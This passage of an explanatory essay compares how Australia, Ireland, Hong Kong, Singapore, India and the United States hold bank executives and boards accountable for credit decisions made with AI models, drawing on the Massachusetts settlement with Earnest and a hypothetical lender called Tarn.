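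The *Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023* defines reasonable steps to include proper governance and risk controls, safeguards against careless delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems. An executive cannot be fined solely for failing in these duties, but a court can fine anyone involved in the bank's own breach. The regulators can disqualify the executive, and the bank must reduce her deferred bonus. Banks generally have to hold back at least 40% of an executive's variable pay for four years, so the reduction can be large. APRA's *Financial Accountability Regime* explains that the bank must also take reasonable steps to ensure that its accountable persons meet their obligations.

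The regime has no special rules for AI. MinterEllison's *FAR is live* asks whether banks anticipated the surge in AI when they mapped responsibilities, and advises them to add AI to those maps. ASIC found in 2024 that firms were adopting AI faster than they were adapting their governance, according to Thomsons' *From awareness to action*. In June 2026, however, APRA and ASIC said they would drop the prescribed list of key functions that a bank must assign to accountable persons, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *APRA and ASIC announce welcome reforms to the Financial Accountability Regime*. The change should reduce paperwork, but it will give banks more discretion over whether any accountable person's record mentions the credit model.

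The regime also leaves out most lenders that do not take deposits, so an online lender could use the same model as a bank and have no accountable person.

Ireland's regime is closer to the British one. It covers senior executives at banks, most insurers and some investment firms, who must take reasonable steps to stop the firm breaking financial services law in their area. The Central Bank of Ireland can also enforce conduct standards against individuals without first proving that the firm broke a rule. One standard requires managers to act in customers' best interests and treat them fairly. An executive in Dublin who ignored Ruth's figures would therefore be in more trouble than one in Sydney, even if the bank's finances never suffered.

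The Central Bank delayed part of the regime by a year after industry groups called elements of it unworkable and a risk to Ireland's competitiveness, according to Business Post's *Central Bank to delay parts of new accountability rules after industry backlash*. The delay applied to non-executive directors but not to the executives who run lending. The Central Bank wants firms to establish clear responsibility for overseeing AI and to control complex systems more tightly, according to a summary in Forvis Mazars' *ECB advances IReF to simplify bank reporting*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Central Bank believes risks from data, models and AI have increased in 2026.

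Hong Kong's Manager-in-Charge rules barely apply to consumer lending. The Securities and Futures Commission, which regulates brokers and fund managers, introduced them in 2017. Firms must name a manager for each of eight core functions, including risk management, IT and their main lines of business. The rules created no new offence, but they help the Commission identify the right person when it uses its existing powers. These include fines of up to HK$10 million or three times the profit made, whichever is higher.

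A Hong Kong broker that uses a model to decide how much clients may borrow to buy shares would have a named manager for that business. A bank that uses a model to approve credit cards answers to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority for its lending, and the Authority's 2019 principles on AI hold the board and senior management accountable for the decisions of the bank's AI systems. The Securities and Futures Commission's 2024 guidance on generative AI language models also puts senior management in charge of overseeing them.

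Singapore asks firms to name responsible managers but has no separate penalty for them. Clifford Chance's *MAS issues guidelines to strengthen culture of responsibility and ethical behaviour* (2020) describes five outcomes that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, expects firms to work towards. Firms should clearly identify the senior managers who run core functions and hold them responsible for their staff and their part of the business. These managers include the chief risk officer, the chief data officer and the heads of business lines. Each manager should acknowledge their role, and the board or head office should approve it.

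The guidelines also cover employees below that level whose decisions could harm a significant share of customers. At Tarn, this could include the analyst who recommends the cut-off. Firms with fewer than 50 employees should still aim for the five outcomes, but MAS does not normally expect them to follow the detailed guidance.

If Tarn's chief risk officer in Singapore ignored the appeals, MAS could reprimand her or take other action under existing laws, but it could not fine her just for not following the guidelines. The record of her responsibilities would mainly help MAS decide whom to question.

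### Boards and senior management together

Singapore has added a second layer for AI that starts with the board. MAS issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that began in November 2025. Under the guidelines, the board and senior management should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, decide how much risk to accept and set policies (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, but firms may adapt their approach to their own risks (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*).

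The draft would make boards and senior managers collectively responsible for ensuring that the firm's risk management could cope with its AI, according to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*. Firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they relied on it. Tarn's card model would score high on all three, because a refusal matters to the applicant, the model combines 300 inputs and no person sees 1,700 of the 2,000 daily applications. The people overseeing such a model would need the ability and authority to do so, which would rule out an arrangement like Daniel's.

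Firms also remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or operate, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Tarn could not tell MAS that its software supplier was responsible for the refusals.

The guidelines' requirements for oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those for model life cycle controls and staff capability follow in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. In the draft, the second group included testing, fairness and human oversight. A board could therefore formally oversee a credit model for a year before MAS expected the bank to meet its testing standards.

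ASIFMA (2026), a financial trade association with about 150 members in Asia, told MAS that the draft made the board's duties too detailed. It wanted boards to set strategy and risk appetite, and to leave daily oversight to committees and executives. That division is sensible, because directors who meet every month or two cannot monitor refusals in Wales. But someone still has to tell them when the limits they set are failing. Tarn's board could have approved an excellent policy on wrongful refusals without ever seeing Ruth's figures.

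ASIFMA also opposed MAS's proposal that firms with material AI risk set up a dedicated cross-department committee, arguing that most already have suitable risk committees. The bureau fault shows why MAS might have wanted one, since a meeting between Tarn's chief operations officer and head of lending could have uncovered the problem. An existing committee could do the same job if it included both of them and received the results of appeals.

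Another of ASIFMA's requests is riskier for borrowers. The association asked MAS to let firms rely on global or regional committees and on a senior risk officer based outside Singapore. International banks often build their models centrally, so a regional officer might understand a model better than anyone in the local office. But an officer in Hong Kong who supervises models in eight countries may never hear about four successful appeals a week in Singapore.

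India is considering a similar emphasis on the firm and its board. In August 2025 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published its committee's report, *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee recommended that every regulated institution adopt a board-approved AI policy, and held that accountability rests with the institution that deploys the AI. Only about a third of the institutions in its survey reported any board-level oversight of AI.

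The committee also recommended that supervisors go easier on a first or isolated failure if the institution had taken proper precautions, such as audits and incident reporting. They would not do so after repeated breaches, gross negligence or a failure to repair known problems. Under this approach, Tarn might escape a penalty for the first few weeks of the bureau fault, before Ruth's appeals revealed a pattern, but not for the months in which it did nothing. An institution cannot earn this leniency by protecting one executive's file, which is an advantage over a safe harbour for individual managers. The report's recommendations do not bind lenders.

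When directors and executives share responsibility for a model, each can assume that someone else has asked about the data. Singapore partly avoids this problem because its older guidelines still require firms to identify who runs lending and risk. In a country with only the board-level guidelines, it would be harder to work out who should have acted.

### The American approach and the Earnest settlement

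American lending law mainly binds the lender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from discriminating, but it doesn't require a bank to name an executive who must answer for its credit model. Bank regulators can still pursue individuals for serious misconduct. In 2020 John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty over the bank's sales practices. Such cases are rare, and the regulator has to establish who was responsible without a statement of responsibilities.

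Massachusetts's settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations shows what happens when a state pursues only the company. Since 2014 Earnest had used AI models in a three-stage process for personal and student loans, and rejected some applicants early through fixed "knockout rules", according to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M over AI lending* (2025). The attorney general, the state's chief law officer, alleged that these practices broke consumer protection and fair lending laws. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) lists the main allegations:

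- Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group even though the model never uses race.
- It trained models on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by its own staff.
- One model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, and this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.
- A knockout rule automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status.
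- Refusal notices were inaccurate, so applicants could not understand their own creditworthiness.

A model can disadvantage a racial group without using race, for example by using the default rate of an applicant's college. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.2 percentage points to an applicant's PD for every percentage point in her college's default rate. Two graduates have the same job, income and debts, and each would have a PD of 1.5% without this input. The first went to a college where 5% of borrowers default, so her PD is 2.5% and Tarn's system would approve her. The second went to one where 12% default, so her PD is 3.9% and the system would send her to Maya. If Black and Hispanic students more often attend colleges of the second kind, the model will disadvantage them more often, and none of them can control whether their former classmates repay.

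The allegation about training data complicates the case for human judgement. A model that learns from underwriters' decisions rather than from whether borrowers repaid copies the underwriters' mistakes. A lender that used to refuse good applicants for no clear reason will go on refusing people like them. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest's staff assessed loans arbitrarily, and National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG settles student loan lender AI based fair lending violations* reports concerns about poor oversight of the process for overriding the models.

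An executive responsible only for AI might have ignored the immigration rule, one of the most direct causes of refusals in the Earnest case. Singapore's draft guidelines did not treat a tool that only follows predefined rules as AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. American model guidance also excludes many simple rules. An executive responsible for all lending decisions would have been responsible for the immigration rule too.

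Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, adopt written policies on AI, set up a detailed governance structure and report regularly to the attorney general. The attorney general's announcement does not name an executive responsible for the alleged faults. No court decided whether the allegations were true, because the parties settled through an assurance of discontinuance, which DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) explains is an agreement that takes the place of a court order.

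### What each arrangement leaves out

Supporters of liability for the firm say the company has the money to compensate people and the power to change its systems. Earnest had to change its model and rules, which a penalty for one executive would not have achieved by itself. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca £81,620, but this did not repair TSB's platform or compensate its customers, and the bank paid the redress.

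But money from a firm doesn't always reach the people it harmed. Earnest's $2.5 million went to the state. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, borrowers can sue for their actual losses and for punitive damages, which a court awards to punish the lender. In a class action, punitive damages are capped at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If the 15,000 women whom Tarn's biased model refused in a year sued together, they could receive at most about $33 each in punitive damages. To recover their actual losses, they would have to prove what the refusals cost them.

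Settlements can also be cheap for a company. Earnest's payment, spread over the 11 years from 2014, comes to about $227,000 a year, perhaps the cost of one or two specialists to test its models. The comparison is rough because the alleged faults may not have lasted all 11 years and the new governance will add to the cost. Still, a lender that expected to pay this much if caught, and thought it might never be caught, would have little financial reason to start testing early.

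Firm liability also depends on someone bringing a case. FBT Gibbons' *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest settlement as an example of states acting while the federal government scaled back enforcement. Borrowers in a less active state could have faced the same kind of model without any official investigating it. Personal accountability has the same weakness, though a manager who fears for her career may act even when an investigation is unlikely.

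A named manager also has a reason to look for problems before a regulator does, whereas a fine on the company falls on its shareholders, perhaps years after the people who approved the model have collected their bonuses and left.

That delay can also defeat personal penalties. An Australian bank that launched a faulty model in 2014 would normally have paid out the deferred part of that year's bonuses by 2019. If the fault was discovered in 2025, the bank could still cut current managers' bonuses, but some of them might have inherited the model. Dated records would show who approved the model, so a regulator could pursue those people if the law allowed it to go back that far.

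The other danger is that a bank removes one manager and changes nothing else. Suppose Tarn dismisses its head of lending over the bureau fault and tells the regulator it has dealt with the matter. Her successor would still have the same data feed, small appeals team and sales targets. A penalty for the bank tied to specific changes, as in the Earnest settlement, would make it harder to leave these problems in place. A regulator could also ask why the board had not given the dismissed manager the budget to hire the staff she needed.

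Personal duties can also produce paperwork. Britain, Ireland and Australia have all trimmed or delayed parts of their regimes after complaints about the burden. Those changes suggest that the burden is real, or at least that banks lobby effectively. Regulators in Australia and Britain have tried to cut administration while keeping the standard of conduct, so the changes don't show that the duties fail.

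These arrangements can work together. A named executive can notice and stop a fault, the board can give her the staff and authority to do so, and the firm can compensate anyone the fault harmed. The executive should be responsible for all lending decisions, including those that depend on fixed rules or underwriters. Otherwise, her responsibility won't cover faults like some of those alleged at Earnest.

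### What studies have found

There is little evidence that making a named person responsible changes how banks behave, and none of the main studies isolates its effect on AI or credit models.

When the PRA evaluated the British regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the PRA was asking firms it supervises whether its own rules worked. Firms may also notice that managers keep better records but not know whether customers are better off.

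Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh studied Australia's 2018 regime for banks, largely through interviews with people it affected. They found signs that responsibilities had become clearer and that executives took more care over risk. Interviews can reveal how people think about their jobs, but bankers may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Australia was also holding a public inquiry into misconduct at its banks when the regime began, which could have had the same effect.

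In 2020, Clifford Chance claimed more narrowly that experience abroad showed these regimes help regulators identify who was responsible for a failure. That is plausible, because the regimes require firms to record who is responsible for what, but it does not show that they prevent failures.

The start of the 2018 regime made a better study possible, because the regime applied to large Australian banks from July 2018 and to smaller ones a year later. Suppose that over that year, refusals reversed on appeal fell from 40 to 30 per 10,000 at the large banks and from 40 to 36 at the small ones. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the regime would account for a fall of six per 10,000 at the large banks.

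Even that result would be hard to interpret, because fewer reversals could mean either that the banks made fewer mistakes or that people like Ruth had become more reluctant to admit them. A year is also too short to measure the effect on defaults. A regulator could learn more by having independent reviewers count the errors in random samples of refusals from before and after a rule change.
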